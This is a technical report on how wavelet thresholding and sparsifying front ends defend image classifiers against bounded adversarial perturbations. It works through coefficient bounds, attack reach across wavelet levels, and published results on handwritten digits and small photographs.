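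Lena's coefficients also have no natural cutoff. Keeping 5% of them gives K = 13,107, and a power law fitted to the table puts the K-th largest coefficient at about 24. Roughly 9,800 others lie within 8 of that value. Random noise with σ = 8 can therefore make thousands of changes to the support, the set of coefficients that the denoiser keeps. An exactly sparse image with large non-zero coefficients would not have this problem.

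The same power law puts about 15% of Lena's coefficients above 8. For an image of this size, Donoho and Johnstone's oracle inequality stops being useful once that share exceeds about 3.9%, so it gives no worthwhile guarantee here, even though Lena is a fairly smooth portrait. Thresholding may still work well, because their oracle would remove about 70% of the squared error on this picture.

### Accuracy after the detail is gone

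An article in *What's Happening in the Mathematical Sciences* shows an everyday scene rebuilt from only its large wavelet coefficients and describes the result as nearly indistinguishable from the original. A classifier may still respond differently to the two images, because nothing in its training forces it to rely on what people see.

Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, trained and tested networks on heavily filtered photographs from ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. Accuracy was above 30% with only the lowest frequencies, which left globs of colour, and above 50% with only high frequencies, which left pictures that were nearly invisible until the researchers rescaled them. The small coefficients that a denoiser discards therefore contain a lot of information about the label.

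Much of it must be redundant, however, because milder filtering reduces accuracy only slightly. In the same study, a network trained on the lowest 45 by 45 of 224 by 224 frequencies, or 4% of the Fourier coefficients, had an accuracy of 70.8%, against 76.2% without the filter. This is encouraging for a defender willing to retrain the classifier. A wavelet denoiser could do better with the same number of coefficients because, unlike a fixed low-pass filter, it can keep a strong edge at a fine level. Shaham and colleagues, who did not retrain, saw clean accuracy fall from 95.6% to 91.1% with soft thresholding and to 85.5% with a low-pass filter, though they did not match the settings for the number of coefficients.

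A network trained on complete images can depend on fine detail in ways that aren't obvious from looking at them. *High-frequency Component Helps Explain the Generalization of Convolutional Neural Networks* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2019) shows eight CIFAR-10 photographs that a network classified correctly. The network also classified them correctly from their high frequencies alone, which people can hardly see, but misclassified them from their low frequencies, which look almost like the original. The researchers picked these eight photographs as illustrations, so the examples don't show how common the effect is.

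Wang and colleagues also trained networks on only the low or only the high frequencies and tested them on normal images. A network trained on all frequencies scored 85.6%, and random guessing would score 10%.

| Share of frequencies counted as low | Trained on low only | Trained on high only |
|---|---|---|
| about 5% | 61.7% | 20.0% |
| about 19% | 71.5% | 9.2% |
| about 43% | 75.2% | 10.0% |
| about 78% | 77.1% | 12.8% |

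The last column seems to contradict Yin and colleagues, who got over 50% accuracy from high frequencies, but they filtered their test images the same way as their training images. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, only the test images contained strong low frequencies, which may have overwhelmed whatever the networks had learned. A milder form of the same mismatch probably lowers the figures in the middle column.

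Wang and colleagues also repeated the split with a different denoiser, truncated singular value decomposition, which approximates an image as the sum of a few products of a column and a row. They found far fewer cases like the eight photographs, so results for Fourier filters may not carry over to wavelet thresholding.

Newer networks still use fine detail, but to very different degrees. *Shape Bias and Robustness Evaluation via Cue Decomposition for Image Classification* (2025) reports how much ImageNet accuracy networks keep when the images are filtered. ResNet-18, a small network from 2015, kept 48% of its accuracy under low-pass filters and 34% under high-pass filters. ConvNeXt-L, a large modern network, kept 74% and 80% respectively. Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023) likewise found in *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* that the frequencies a network is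 sensitive to depend on its data, training method and architecture.

Large pretrained image encoders vary too. *Text Is Just Another Shot in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports an experiment that removed everything below 32 cycles per image and trained a linear classifier on each encoder's output, using 16 examples per class. Across 11 datasets, DINOv3, which learned from images alone, kept an average of 65% of its normal accuracy, while CLIP, which learned from images with captions, kept 49%. *ResVision* (2026) describes a vision-language model whose encoder acts as a low-pass filter. Each output vector represents a region 32 pixels wide, and a linear reconstruction from one vector recovers stripes well only up to 0.77 cycles per region. The encoder's first stage preserves stripes up to 16 cycles per region, the most that the pixels can show. Some finer detail could survive in the output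 in a form that a linear reconstruction misses.

Blurring can have little effect on accuracy for broad categories, even without retraining. In *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026) tested a large CLIP model on distorted pictures from 16 classes such as "bear" and "bicycle". Shrinking the pictures from 224 by 224 to 64 by 64 pixels and enlarging them again discards 92% of the values, but accuracy fell only from 78% to 75%. A stronger blur reduced it to 72%, the same as the average human score, and made the model's mistakes more like people's. Agreement between their errors, measured by kappa (where 0 means chance agreement), rose from 0.28 to 0.37, compared with an average of 0.43 between two people. Telling a bear from a bicycle needs little fine detail, but ImageNet also includes more than a hundred breeds of dog.

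In some fields the largest coefficients are misleading. In *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning*, Şirin, Hou and colleagues (2026) removed cosine components from images of tissue, fabric, terrain and other textures, and retrained the networks after each removal. Removing the lowest frequencies raised accuracy by up to 10%, because the networks had been relying on shading and camera effects. On CIFAR-10 the gain was only 0.6%. Removing high frequencies did little harm on textures or CIFAR-10, but on textures this was partly because the networks had used those frequencies poorly. A defence that keeps the largest coefficients would preserve the shading and delete much of the useful texture.

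### Digits, small photographs and full-size photographs

The share of coefficients needed to represent an image depends on its size. Suppose a single edge runs from top to bottom of an n-by-n-pixel image. At level j it crosses about n/2^j blocks, so over all levels it crosses about n blocks, with at most three wavelets in each. The edge therefore uses up to 3n of the n² coefficients, or 3/n of them, which is 0.6% for a 512-by-512 photograph and 9% for a 32-by-32 one.

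CIFAR-10 images show whole scenes in few pixels, so they have many edges for their size. They also lack the fine levels, where large photographs are sparsest. Yin and colleagues' results are consistent with this. Their filters kept 22% of the frequencies on CIFAR-10, over five times the share kept on ImageNet, and accuracy still fell from 96.3% to 92.4%. Experiments on CIFAR-10 may therefore understate how well a sparse defence would work on full-size photographs.

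Images of handwritten digits are sparser than photographs, even though they are smaller still. In MNIST, the standard collection, each image is 28 by 28 pixels, but the digit fits into a 20 by 20 box, so the margin alone leaves nearly half of the pixels blank. The background is exactly black, so every wavelet that lies wholly within it has a coefficient of exactly zero. The strokes are nearly white, which makes the remaining coefficients large. This is close to true K-sparsity, because the sorted list of coefficients ends in a long run of zeros, where a photograph has thousands of small nonzero coefficients.

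Digit classification also tolerates more denoising. The rough shape of the strokes is enough to tell a 3 from a 7, so a denoiser can remove almost all fine detail without hiding the label. Because most of the pixels are black, the digits are already fairly sparse before any transform. So even if a wavelet defence works on them, the wavelets may not be the reason.

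## What a bounded pixel change can do to wavelet coefficients

Thresholding removes a perturbation only where the perturbation's coefficients are small. An l-infinity attacker who changes each pixel by at most ε can move a Haar coefficient by up to 2ε at the finest level, and this limit doubles with every coarser level. Random noise of the same size moves a typical coefficient by about ε at every level.

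Unless a source is named, the figures below are this report's own calculations. They assume a greyscale image, the orthonormal Haar basis, and pixel values far enough from black and white to move by ε in either direction.

### The largest change to one coefficient

Adding a perturbation e to an image adds ψ_k·e to coefficient k. This sum has the same form as the change in a linear classifier's total, with the wavelet in place of the weights, so the same limit applies:

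|ψ_k·e| ≤ ε(|ψ_k[1]| + … + |ψ_k[N]|) = ε‖ψ_k‖₁.

The attacker reaches this bound with e = ε·sign(ψ_k). *Sparsity-based Defense against Adversarial Attacks on Linear Classifiers* (Marzi, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues, 2018) uses the bound to work out when an attack cannot change which coefficients a denoiser keeps.

A Haar wavelet at level j covers 4^j pixels and has the value 2^−j or −2^−j at each, so ‖ψ_k‖₁ = 4^j × 2^−j = 2^j. The attacker can move its coefficient by

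ε·2^j,

which is 2ε at level 1, 4ε at level 2 and 8ε at level 3.

If the two halves of a wavelet's block have average brightness a and b, the coefficient is 2^j(a − b)/2. An attacker can raise one average by ε and lower the other by ε, which changes a − b by 2ε whatever the size of the block. The coefficient therefore changes by 2^j ε, which doubles each time j increases by one. Random changes have less effect than these coordinated ones because they mostly cancel when averaged over a large block.

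The assumption about black and white matters for handwritten digits. If the attacked image must keep its pixel values in the valid range, a black pixel cannot get darker. On a black background, the attacker can then brighten one half of the block but cannot darken the other, so the limit falls to ε·2^(j−1).

Other wavelets have a different constant, but the limit still roughly doubles with each level, because a wavelet at the next level is the same shape stretched to twice the width and height and halved in value. When the discrete cosine transform (DCT) is applied to a whole 256-by-256 image, each of its patterns spans all the pixels, so the attacker can move any single coefficient by at least 207ε. In the Haar basis, three quarters of the coefficients belong to level 1 and can move by only 2ε. Marzi and colleagues expected wavelets to work better than the DCT for this reason. JPEG's 8-by-8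 blocks reduce the DCT's disadvantage, because the limit for each coefficient is then between 6.6ε and 8ε, about the same as for a level-3 Haar wavelet.

### Random and chosen perturbations of a 256-by-256 image

Suppose each pixel value rises or falls by ε, with independent random signs. Like Gaussian noise with σ = ε, this changes a typical coefficient by about ε at every level. For an image of this size, the universal threshold is then 4.71ε.

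On a blank image, that threshold would almost certainly remove all of the random noise. No coefficient at level 1 or 2 could exceed it, and there is about a 1% chance that any of the 4,095 coefficients at coarser levels would.

At levels 1 and 2, an attacker can't lift a zero coefficient over the threshold of 4.71ε, because they can change it by at most 2ε and 4ε respectively. These two levels contain 61,440 coefficients, or 94% of the total. From level 3 on, an attacker can lift a zero coefficient over the threshold.

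The attacker can also move many coefficients at once. Haar wavelets of one orientation at one level do not overlap, and together they cover the image like tiles. Setting e = ε·sign(ψ_k) on every tile moves all N/4^j coefficients by the full ε·2^j. Their squares add up to

(N/4^j) × (ε·2^j)² = ε²N,

which is the total energy of a perturbation that changes every pixel by ε. Nothing is left for any other coefficient. Random noise puts only 1/4^j of its energy into the same subband, or 1/64 at level 3.

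The table shows how much of such a perturbation survives the universal threshold on a blank image.

| Level | Wavelets of one orientation | Typical random change | Largest chosen change | Energy left, hard | Energy left, soft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16,384 | ε | 2ε | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 4,096 | ε | 4ε | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | 1,024 | ε | 8ε | 100% | 17% |
| 4 | 256 | ε | 16ε | 100% | 50% |
| 5 | 64 | ε | 32ε | 100% | 73% |
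| 6 | 16 | ε | 64ε | 100% | 86% |
| 7 | 4 | ε | 128ε | 100% | 93% |
| 8 | 1 | ε | 256ε | 100% | 96% |

At level 3 the perturbation can consist of vertical bars four pixels wide, alternately brighter and darker by ε. The attacker can reverse the sign in any of the 1,024 tiles, and so still has many ways to adapt the pattern to a particular classifier.

The energy limit still restricts the attacker. The squared changes sum to at most ε²N, so no perturbation can lift more than N/(2 ln N) zero coefficients over the universal threshold, which is about 2,950 here, or 4.5% of them. This limit holds for any orthonormal basis, including smoother wavelets. Because smoother wavelets overlap their neighbours, an attacker also generally cannot move a whole subband by the full amount at once.

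Image size makes little difference, except in very small images. In a 32-by-32 image the universal threshold is 3.72ε, so the attacker can also use level 2. To block level 3, the threshold would have to reach 8ε, which would require an image of about 79 trillion pixels.

A perturbation can move wavelet coefficients without changing the label. For a linear classifier whose weights are independent Gaussian draws, the best perturbation confined to one orientation at level j changes the classifier's score only 1/2^j as much as the best unrestricted perturbation. An attacker who confines the perturbation to one orientation at level 3 to get past the threshold therefore loses seven eighths of the effect. The remaining effect is still about 25 times that of typical random noise of the same size. The attacker loses less if the weights respond more to coarse patterns than random weights would.

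### The attacker's reach compared with the picture

The coarse coefficients that an attacker can change by 256ε are already large. Under a 1/f² spectrum, every wavelet level has about the same total energy. Each level has a quarter as many coefficients as the next finer one, so their mean square is four times as large and their root-mean-square size is twice as large. The typical coefficient size therefore grows as 2^j, at the same rate as the largest change the attacker can make.

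Scale invariance leads to the same result without using the spectrum. Shrinking an image by averaging each 2-by-2 block of pixels makes each level-j Haar coefficient of the small image exactly half of a level-(j + 1) coefficient of the original. In *Pattern theory*, Mumford describes the hypothesis that a large collection of photographs has the same statistics before and after this averaging. His main reason is that a photographer can stand nearer to any scene or farther from it. If the hypothesis holds, coefficients at each level have the same distribution as those one level finer, but doubled, so the rare large coefficients double in size along with the average.

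Lee, Mumford and Huang (2001) report that the invariance is inexact but held approximately in every large image collection they knew of. *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions* describes a test by Ruderman and William Bialek, who averaged photographs over blocks from 1 to 32 pixels wide and found identical distributions of contrast. But they rescaled each distribution to the same variance before comparing them, so their test supports only the constant shape, and the evidence for the doubling in size comes from the spectrum.

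The following figures are for a 256-by-256 photograph with an exact 1/f² spectrum, a pixel standard deviation of 50 grey levels, and equal energy in the three orientations. The budget is ε = 8 grey levels.

| Level | Typical image coefficient | Random change | Largest chosen change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 8 (39%) | 16 (78%) |
| 3 | 82 | 8 (10%) | 64 (78%) |
| 5 | 327 | 8 (2.4%) | 256 (78%) |
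| 8 | 2,613 | 8 (0.3%) | 2,048 (78%) |

Random noise matters mostly at fine scales. *A Fourier Space Perspective on Diffusion Models* (2025), which studies models that generate images by learning to remove Gaussian noise, reports that the signal-to-noise ratio is orders of magnitude higher at low frequencies than at high ones. A denoiser for random noise can therefore leave the coarse coefficients unchanged, and most software does. This is unsafe against an adversarial perturbation, because the attacker can do as much relative damage at the coarsest level as at the finest.

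The 78% is relative to the root-mean-square coefficient, which a few large values dominate. Most coefficients are smaller than this, and the attacker can change many of them by more than their own size.

How the attacker's reach compares with typical coefficients also depends on the spectral exponent β. If the power spectrum falls as 1/f^β, typical coefficients at level j grow as 2^(jβ/2), and the attacker's relative reach changes by a factor of 2^(1−β/2) per level. Ruderman's η = 0.19 corresponds to β = 1.81, for which the relative reach grows by a factor of about 1.6 between levels 1 and 8. *Spectral Progressive Diffusion for Efficient Image and Video Generation* (2026) gives a typical range of 2 to 3 for β. At β = 3, the relative reach falls by a factor of about 11 over the same levels, so the fine details are the most exposed.

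A defender could set the threshold at level j to ε·2^j, so that no perturbation could push a zero coefficient above the threshold at any scale. But in the example above, this threshold would equal 78% of the typical image coefficient at every level. It would remove every contrast smaller than 2ε, or 16 grey levels, including the gentle shading that a denoiser for random noise keeps.

Ordinary attacks may not exploit the coarse scales much. Pei, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification from the Perspective of the Frequency Domain*, compared the Fourier transforms of images before and after attack, using several networks, attack methods and budgets. Damage to both the amplitude (strength) and the phase (position) of the waves tended to increase with frequency, and the low-frequency amplitudes were almost unaffected. The phase result is weak evidence about where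 the attacks put their energy, because weak waves are easier to shift than strong ones. Photographs have the least energy at high frequencies, so even a perturbation with equal energy at all frequencies would do the most phase damage there. In any case, attackers who expect no denoiser have no reason to prefer coarse patterns, but knowing about a wavelet threshold would give them one.

### Changing which coefficients survive

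Real photographs have coefficients near the threshold, and the attacker can push these across it in either direction. At level 1, for example, with a threshold of 4.71ε, the attacker can raise a coefficient from 3ε to 5ε so that it is kept, or lower one from 6ε to 4ε so that it is removed. Thresholding therefore blocks the attacker's changes at the fine levels only where the picture is flat.

With ε = 8 and hard thresholding at 4.71ε, the denoiser by itself deletes a level-1 coefficient if the contrast between the two halves of its block is below about 38 grey levels. At level 3, the cutoff is about 9. An attacker can raise either cutoff by 2ε = 16 grey levels, to about 54 and 25. At level 3, the attacker can therefore remove an edge nearly three times as strong as the weakest edge that survives without an attack.

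Marzi and colleagues give a condition under which none of this can happen. Their denoiser is a sparsifying front end, which keeps the K largest coefficients, and their image is exactly K-sparse. Let λ be the size of its smallest non-zero coefficient. The support stays the same if

λ/ε > 2·max_k ‖ψ_k‖₁.

The bound implies that an attack can shrink a kept coefficient by at most ε·max‖ψ_k‖₁ and raise a zero coefficient to at most the same amount. If λ is more than twice this amount, every kept coefficient remains larger than every discarded one.

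They conclude that localised patterns make the condition easier to meet, but the maximum is over all the patterns, and the coarsest wavelets in a full transform are not localised. For a 256-by-256 image, the maximum is 256 for the full Haar basis, the same as for the DCT. With ε = 8, λ would have to exceed 4,096. Haar coefficients at levels 1 to 5 can reach at most 4,080, at level 5, so only an image made of flat 32-by-32 blocks could satisfy the condition.

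A defender can do better by stopping the transform at level 3 and always keeping the remaining averages. The maximum over the coefficients that might be kept or dropped is then 8, so λ only has to exceed 16ε, which is 128. An image with only a few very strong edges can meet this condition, but photographs do not, because their coefficients have no natural cutoff.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and supports can be much more stable in practice. When Gopalakrishnan and colleagues attacked classifiers of handwritten digits, nearly all of the kept coefficients stayed the same for most images. When the support shifted, the output could look badly distorted, but the classifier could still be right. The overlap had almost the same distribution whether the defence failed or succeeded, so changes in the support probably weren't the main cause of the failures. But these attacks aimed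 to change the classifier's output, not the support, and digits are unusually sparse. An attacker who targeted the support of a photograph could probably change much more of it.

The four-pixel row from the introduction to the Haar transform, (9, 7, 3, 5), shows all the possible outcomes. Its coefficients are 12, 4, 1.41 and −1.41. Hard thresholding at 3 keeps the first two and gives (8, 8, 4, 4). In one dimension the reach at level j is ε·2^(j/2), so an attacker with a budget of ε = 1 can move the left–right coefficient by up to 2 and each fine coefficient by up to 1.41.

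| Perturbation | Perturbed row | Left–right coefficient | Output | Change in each output pixel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | (9, 7, 3, 5) | 4 | (8, 8, 4, 4) | 0 |
| (1, −1, 1, −1) | (10, 6, 4, 4) | 4 | (8, 8, 4, 4) | 0 |
| (1, 1, −1, −1) | (10, 8, 2, 4) | 6 | (9, 9, 3, 3) | 1 |
| (−1, −1, 1, 1) | (8, 6, 4, 6) | 2, deleted | (6, 6, 6, 6) | 2 |

The alternating perturbation changes the fine coefficients to 2.83 and 0. Both are below the threshold, so the denoiser removes the perturbation completely. The perturbation (1, 1, −1, −1) has the same size at every pixel, but all of it goes into a coefficient that the denoiser keeps, so it passes through in full. Reversing its signs pushes the left–right coefficient below the threshold, which removes the edge and changes every output pixel by twice the budget.

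Hard thresholding can amplify an attack far more than this. If the threshold were 3.9 instead of 3, the clean output would be the same, but a perturbation of only 0.06 per pixel would reduce the left–right coefficient to 3.88, and thresholding would delete it. Each output pixel would again change by 2, about 33 times the change in each input pixel.

Soft thresholding avoids these jumps because it never moves two coefficients farther apart than they already were. At a threshold of 3, it turns the clean row into (6.5, 6.5, 5.5, 5.5), and the perturbation (−1, −1, 1, 1) again gives (6, 6, 6, 6), so each pixel changes by only 0.5. However, it reduces the edge from 4 to 1 even without an attack. It also limits only the total squared change, so a single pixel can still exceed the budget. Suppose that on another row the denoiser keeps the overall brightness and the contrast between the first two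 pixels, but drops the left–right contrast. The perturbation (1, −1, −1, −1) can then become (0.5, −1.5, −0.5, −0.5), which exceeds the budget at the second pixel.

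## Keeping only the K largest coefficients: the theorem and the digit experiments

A sparsifying front end keeps the K largest of an image's N coefficients, so it removes most of a perturbation that is spread evenly over all N. Marzi and colleagues proved that, for a linear classifier, this reduces the effect of an attack designed without knowledge of the defence to about K/N of what it was. They proved nearly the same for an adaptive attack, but only under an assumption about the basis that does not hold for coarse wavelets. Without that assumption, an adaptive attack can keep √(K/N) of its effect, which is 14% instead of 2% when K/N = 2%. The defence still works fairly well on handwritten digits when the perturbation is small. On CIFAR-10, it lowers accuracy on unattacked images by 29 points.

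### The front end and the two attacks

Unlike wavelet shrinkage, the front end needs no estimate of the noise level, only a choice of K. Suppose that the image is exactly K-sparse and that the perturbation e leaves the support S unchanged, as the condition λ/ε > 2·max‖ψ_k‖₁ guarantees. The output is then x + P_K e, where

P_K e = Σ (ψ_k·e)ψ_k, summed over the k in S.

The vector P_K e is the part of the perturbation e that lies in the K patterns the picture uses. It changes the score of a linear classifier with weights w by w·P_K e. Because P_K is an orthogonal projection, this equals (P_K w)·e, so the attacker faces the same problem as before, with P_K w in place of w.

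| Situation | Perturbation | Change in the score |
|---|---|---|
| No front end | ε·sign(w) | ε‖w‖₁ |
| Front end, unaware attacker | ε·sign(w) | ε·\|sign(w)·P_K w\| |
| Front end, adaptive attacker | ε·sign(P_K w) | ε‖P_K w‖₁ |

For the earlier row (9, 7, 3, 5), with K = 2 and ε = 1, the front end keeps the overall brightness and the left–right contrast, which amounts to averaging each pair of pixels. If the weights are w = (3, 1, −2, 1), then P_K w = (2, 2, −0.5, −0.5). Without the front end, the best attack is (1, 1, −1, 1), which moves the score by 7. With the front end, the same perturbation moves the score by only 4, because its last two entries cancel. An adaptive attacker uses (1, 1, −1, −1) instead and moves it by 5.

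The adaptive formula gives the worst-case change in the score only while the support, the set of kept coefficients, stays fixed. Pushing a kept coefficient c out of the top K changes the score by |c|·|ψ_k·w|, which can be much larger than the formula's value. The theorems do not cover this kind of attack.

### Why the unaware attack shrinks to K/N

Whether P_K w is small depends on the weights. Marzi and colleagues assume the weights are independent draws from one distribution with zero mean and median, mean absolute value μ and standard deviation σ. Without a front end, the attack's effect ε‖w‖₁ is then close to εμN.

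The sum w·sign(w), which equals ‖w‖₁, splits into one part for each pattern:

‖w‖₁ = Σ (ψ_k·w)(ψ_k·sign(w)), summed over all N patterns.

Each part has an average of μ, whatever the basis. When we multiply out the two inner products, the terms that pair different pixels average to zero, and the rest add up to μ times the squared length of ψ_k, which is one. The front end keeps K of the N parts, so their expected sum is μK. The variance of this sum is at most K(σ² + μ²), so it typically differs from μK by an amount proportional to √K, which becomes negligible relative to μK as K grows, and the unaware attack therefore keeps K/N of its effect.

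The approximation is rough for small K. With Gaussian weights and K = 15, which was about the value that worked best on digits, the variance bound allows a typical deviation of about 40% of the mean.

### How much the adaptive attack keeps

For the adaptive attack, Marzi and colleagues start from the triangle inequality:

‖P_K w‖₁ ≤ Σ |ψ_k·w|·‖ψ_k‖₁, summed over the k in S.

By the central limit theorem, each ψ_k·w is roughly Gaussian with standard deviation σ if no single pixel dominates the pattern. The largest of K such values exceeds σ by a factor that grows very slowly with K. If every ‖ψ_k‖₁ also grows no faster than log N, the sum is at most K·polylog(N), where polylog(N) is some power of log N. The adaptive attack then keeps at most a fraction K·polylog(N)/N of its effect.

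A full Haar transform violates the assumption, because ‖ψ_k‖₁ = 2^j reaches √N at the coarsest level. In a 256-by-256 image, ln N is about 11, so ‖ψ_k‖₁ is below ln N only at levels 1 to 3. Stopping the transform at level 3 would leave 1,024 block averages. Almost all of these are large in an image of normal brightness, so they would take up most of the 1,311 coefficients kept at K/N = 2%. Even a single factor of ln N also matters at this image size, because it turns 2% into 22%.

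The exact effect is easy to calculate for one orientation at one Haar level. The K = N/4^j wavelets do not overlap, so the triangle inequality becomes an equality:

‖P_K w‖₁ = 2^j·Σ |ψ_k·w|.

If the weights are Gaussian, each ψ_k·w is Gaussian with the same standard deviation as a single weight, and its average size is μ. The expected value of the sum is therefore μK, and since 2^j = √(N/K), the total is

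μK·√(N/K) = μ√(KN).

Dividing by μN, the effect without a front end, leaves √(K/N).

| Subband kept | K/N | Unaware attack keeps | Adaptive attack keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| Level 2 | 6.3% | 6.3% | 25% |
| Level 3 | 1.6% | 1.6% | 12.5% |
| Level 4 | 0.4% | 0.4% | 6.3% |

Keeping several subbands can give the same result as keeping one. For example, a front end that keeps every coefficient coarser than level 3 replaces each 8-by-8 block with its average. It keeps 1.6% of the coefficients, and an attacker who brightens or darkens whole blocks keeps 12.5% of the effect, as in the table.

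For an arbitrary support, let s_i be the sum of the squared values that the kept patterns take at pixel i. These numbers lie between 0 and 1 and add up to K. With Gaussian weights, entry i of P_K w has an average size of μ√s_i, so the adaptive attack keeps a share of

(√s_1 + … + √s_N)/N.

This always lies between K/N and √(K/N). It reaches √(K/N) when the kept patterns cover all pixels equally, and falls to K/N only when they reproduce K pixels perfectly and do not affect the others. Wavelets clustered along a few edges give a value in between, and a photograph with detail everywhere gives one closer to the upper limit.

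Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) reached a compatible result in *Robustness of classifiers* by confining the attacker to a random m-dimensional subspace of the d-dimensional input space and measuring perturbations by their Euclidean length. For a linear classifier, the smallest perturbation that changes the label is then about √(d/m) times as long as the smallest unrestricted one. An attacker confined to 1% of the dimensions therefore needs a perturbation about ten times as long, which may still be too faint to see.

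Awasthi, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial robustness via robust low rank representations*, studied how much of an l-infinity perturbation can remain after a fixed projection onto r dimensions. For an image of N pixels and a budget of 1 per pixel, the greatest possible Euclidean length after projection lies between √r and √N. A Haar subband reaches √N, the length of the full perturbation. To limit the perturbation, the kept subspace must therefore have few dimensions and also consist of vectors concentrated on few pixels. They search for such subspaces with sparse principal component analysis, which learns patterns that each involve few pixels.

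An attacker cannot change the support of a fixed projection, which is an advantage over picking the K largest coefficients for each image. *Sparse Representations Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers* (2025) uses this to certify linear classifiers exactly. The label cannot change as long as ε is below the classifier's margin divided by the l1 norm of its weights mapped back to pixel space. This norm is the counterpart of ‖P_K w‖₁.

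### When the weights are not random and the image is not sparse

A defender needs to compare how far the attack moves the score with the size of the score it has to overturn. In one example, the image is a 256-by-256 photograph with its mean subtracted and a pixel standard deviation of 50, and the attack has a budget of 8 grey levels. If the classifier has random Gaussian weights and no defence, the attack moves the score by about 33 times its typical size. With K/N = 2%, this ratio falls to 0.65 for the unaware attack and up to 4.6 for the adaptive attack. The difference between K/N and √(K/N) can therefore decide whether the defence works. A trained classifier usually has larger scores relative to the size of its weights, which would make all three ratios smaller.

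Training also makes the weights depend on the patterns in the image, whereas the theorems assume the two are independent. The weights of a linear support vector machine, the classifier in the digit experiments, are a weighted sum of its training images. When the researchers retrain it on sparsified images, the weights shift towards the patterns most used to represent digits, which are the ones the front end keeps. In the extreme case, w lies entirely within the kept patterns, so P_K w = w and the front end does not weaken the attack at all. However, retraining may also make the classifier more robust by removing weights that respond to fine noise. The published comparisons change the front end and the training images together, so they cannot separate the two effects.

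The assumption of exact sparsity fails for a different reason. If a photograph is compressible but not exactly sparse, the front end changes the score even without an attack. For a random classifier, the ratio of the typical shift to the typical score equals the reconstruction error divided by the standard deviation of the pixels. Keeping 2% of the coefficients gives a ratio of about 17% for the portrait of Lena and 42% for the mandrill, again with a standard deviation of 50. Retraining can recover some of this loss, but it can't recover the label of an image if the front end has removed the detail that distinguishes it.

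### From a linear classifier to a network

To extend the theory, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues consider a network with one hidden layer. Unit i outputs w_i·x − b_i if that is positive and zero otherwise, so it behaves like a switch s_i that is either 1 or 0. If the output layer gives unit i a weight of a_i, the whole network computes

y(x) = w_eq·x − b_eq, with w_eq = Σ s_i a_i w_i and b_eq = Σ s_i a_i b_i.

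The equivalent weights w_eq depend on the image only through the switches. A perturbation changes the output directly through these weights, exactly as in a linear classifier, and also flips some switches, which changes the weights. If few switches flip, the first effect dominates and the linear results hold approximately. Deeper networks have the same form, with many more switches.

Gopalakrishnan and colleagues prove that the share of flipped switches tends to zero for small attack steps in large random networks. However, the proof requires each bias b_i to be at least a fixed fraction of ‖w_i‖₁, which grows in proportion to N. Since they scale every image to length one, w_i·x stays about the same size as N grows. The bias therefore determines almost every switch regardless of the image, and a network whose switches never change is linear. The theorem is correct, but it is of very little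 use for defending networks that do more than a linear classifier can.

Their measurements provide better support. In a four-layer network for digits, only a small percentage of the switches flipped on average in each step of 0.01, though the flips can add up over hundreds of steps. Fawzi and colleagues proved that the factor √(d/m) also holds for nonlinear classifiers whose decision boundary is only slightly curved, and found that it predicted the behaviour of several deep networks very accurately. This suggests that linear estimates can be useful for real networks, though the tests used Euclidean length and random subspaces, not wavelets chosen to suit each image.

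The linear model also leads to a stronger attack than FGSM when there are more than two classes. FGSM follows the gradient of the loss, which combines all the wrong classes. For each wrong class, the locally linear attack computes the best perturbation for raising that class's score above the true class's, then uses the most damaging one. Against the undefended digit network at ε = 0.2, one step of this attack reduced accuracy to 28.43%, compared with 42.01% for FGSM.

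### Telling 3s from 7s

Both papers test the linear theory on images of 3s and 7s from MNIST, keep 2% of the coefficients and retrain the classifier on sparsified images. Marzi and colleagues scale pixel values to between −1 and 1 and use ε = 0.25, which is 0.125 on the usual scale from 0 to 1.

| | Marzi and colleagues | Gopalakrishnan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Wavelet | Cohen–Daubechies–Feauveau 9/7 | Daubechies-5 |
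| Budget (0-to-1 scale) | 0.125 | 0.1 |
| No front end, no attack | 98.20% | 98.64% |
| No front end, attack | 0% | 0.25% |
| Front end, unaware attack | 97.31% | 98.37% |
| Front end, adaptive attack | 94.62% | 95.37% |

This is a large improvement, and most of it remains when the attacker knows about the front end. In the earlier experiment, the defended classifier's accuracy without an attack was 98.59%, slightly higher than the undefended one's. It fell by 1.3 points when the attacker didn't know about the front end and by 4.0 points when the attacker adapted to it.

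The results do not test the K/N rule very precisely, though. At ε = 0.1, an attack that kept 2% of its effect would be as strong as an undefended attack with ε = 0.002, and keeping 14% would correspond to ε = 0.014. Both are weak attacks on digits with nearly black-and-white pixels. The theorems also do not strictly apply to the 9/7 wavelet in the earlier experiment, because it isn't orthonormal.

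At larger K or ε, the adaptive attack did less damage than the unaware one. An attacker who knows more can always fall back on the simpler attack, so this only means that the adaptive attack was badly designed. It computed P_K w from the support of the clean image, but the perturbation changed the support, so the front end kept other patterns and the attack targeted what both papers call the "wrong subspace".

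The repair is iterated projection. Starting from the unaware perturbation, the attacker finds the support of the perturbed image, projects w onto it, computes a new perturbation and repeats:

e_(i+1) = ε·sign(P_K w), with P_K taken from the support of x + e_i.

*Signal Models for Robust Deep Learning* (Gopalakrishnan, 2020), a doctoral thesis on this defence and related topics, uses smaller steps that add up, so the support changes less between rounds. Iterated projection did better where the first version had failed. The researchers considered that case unimportant because a front end with a large K removes too little of the perturbation, and a perturbation with a large ε is visible.

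### Ten digits and a deeper network

The harder test used all ten digits, a four-layer convolutional network, a short wavelet called Coiflet-1 and K/N = 3.5%, or 27 coefficients. Without an attack, the front end reduced accuracy only from 99.31% to 98.97%. At ε = 0.2, PGD with 100 random restarts reduced accuracy to 5.12% for the undefended network and 61.04% for the defended one. An image counted as correct only if the network classified it correctly on every restart.

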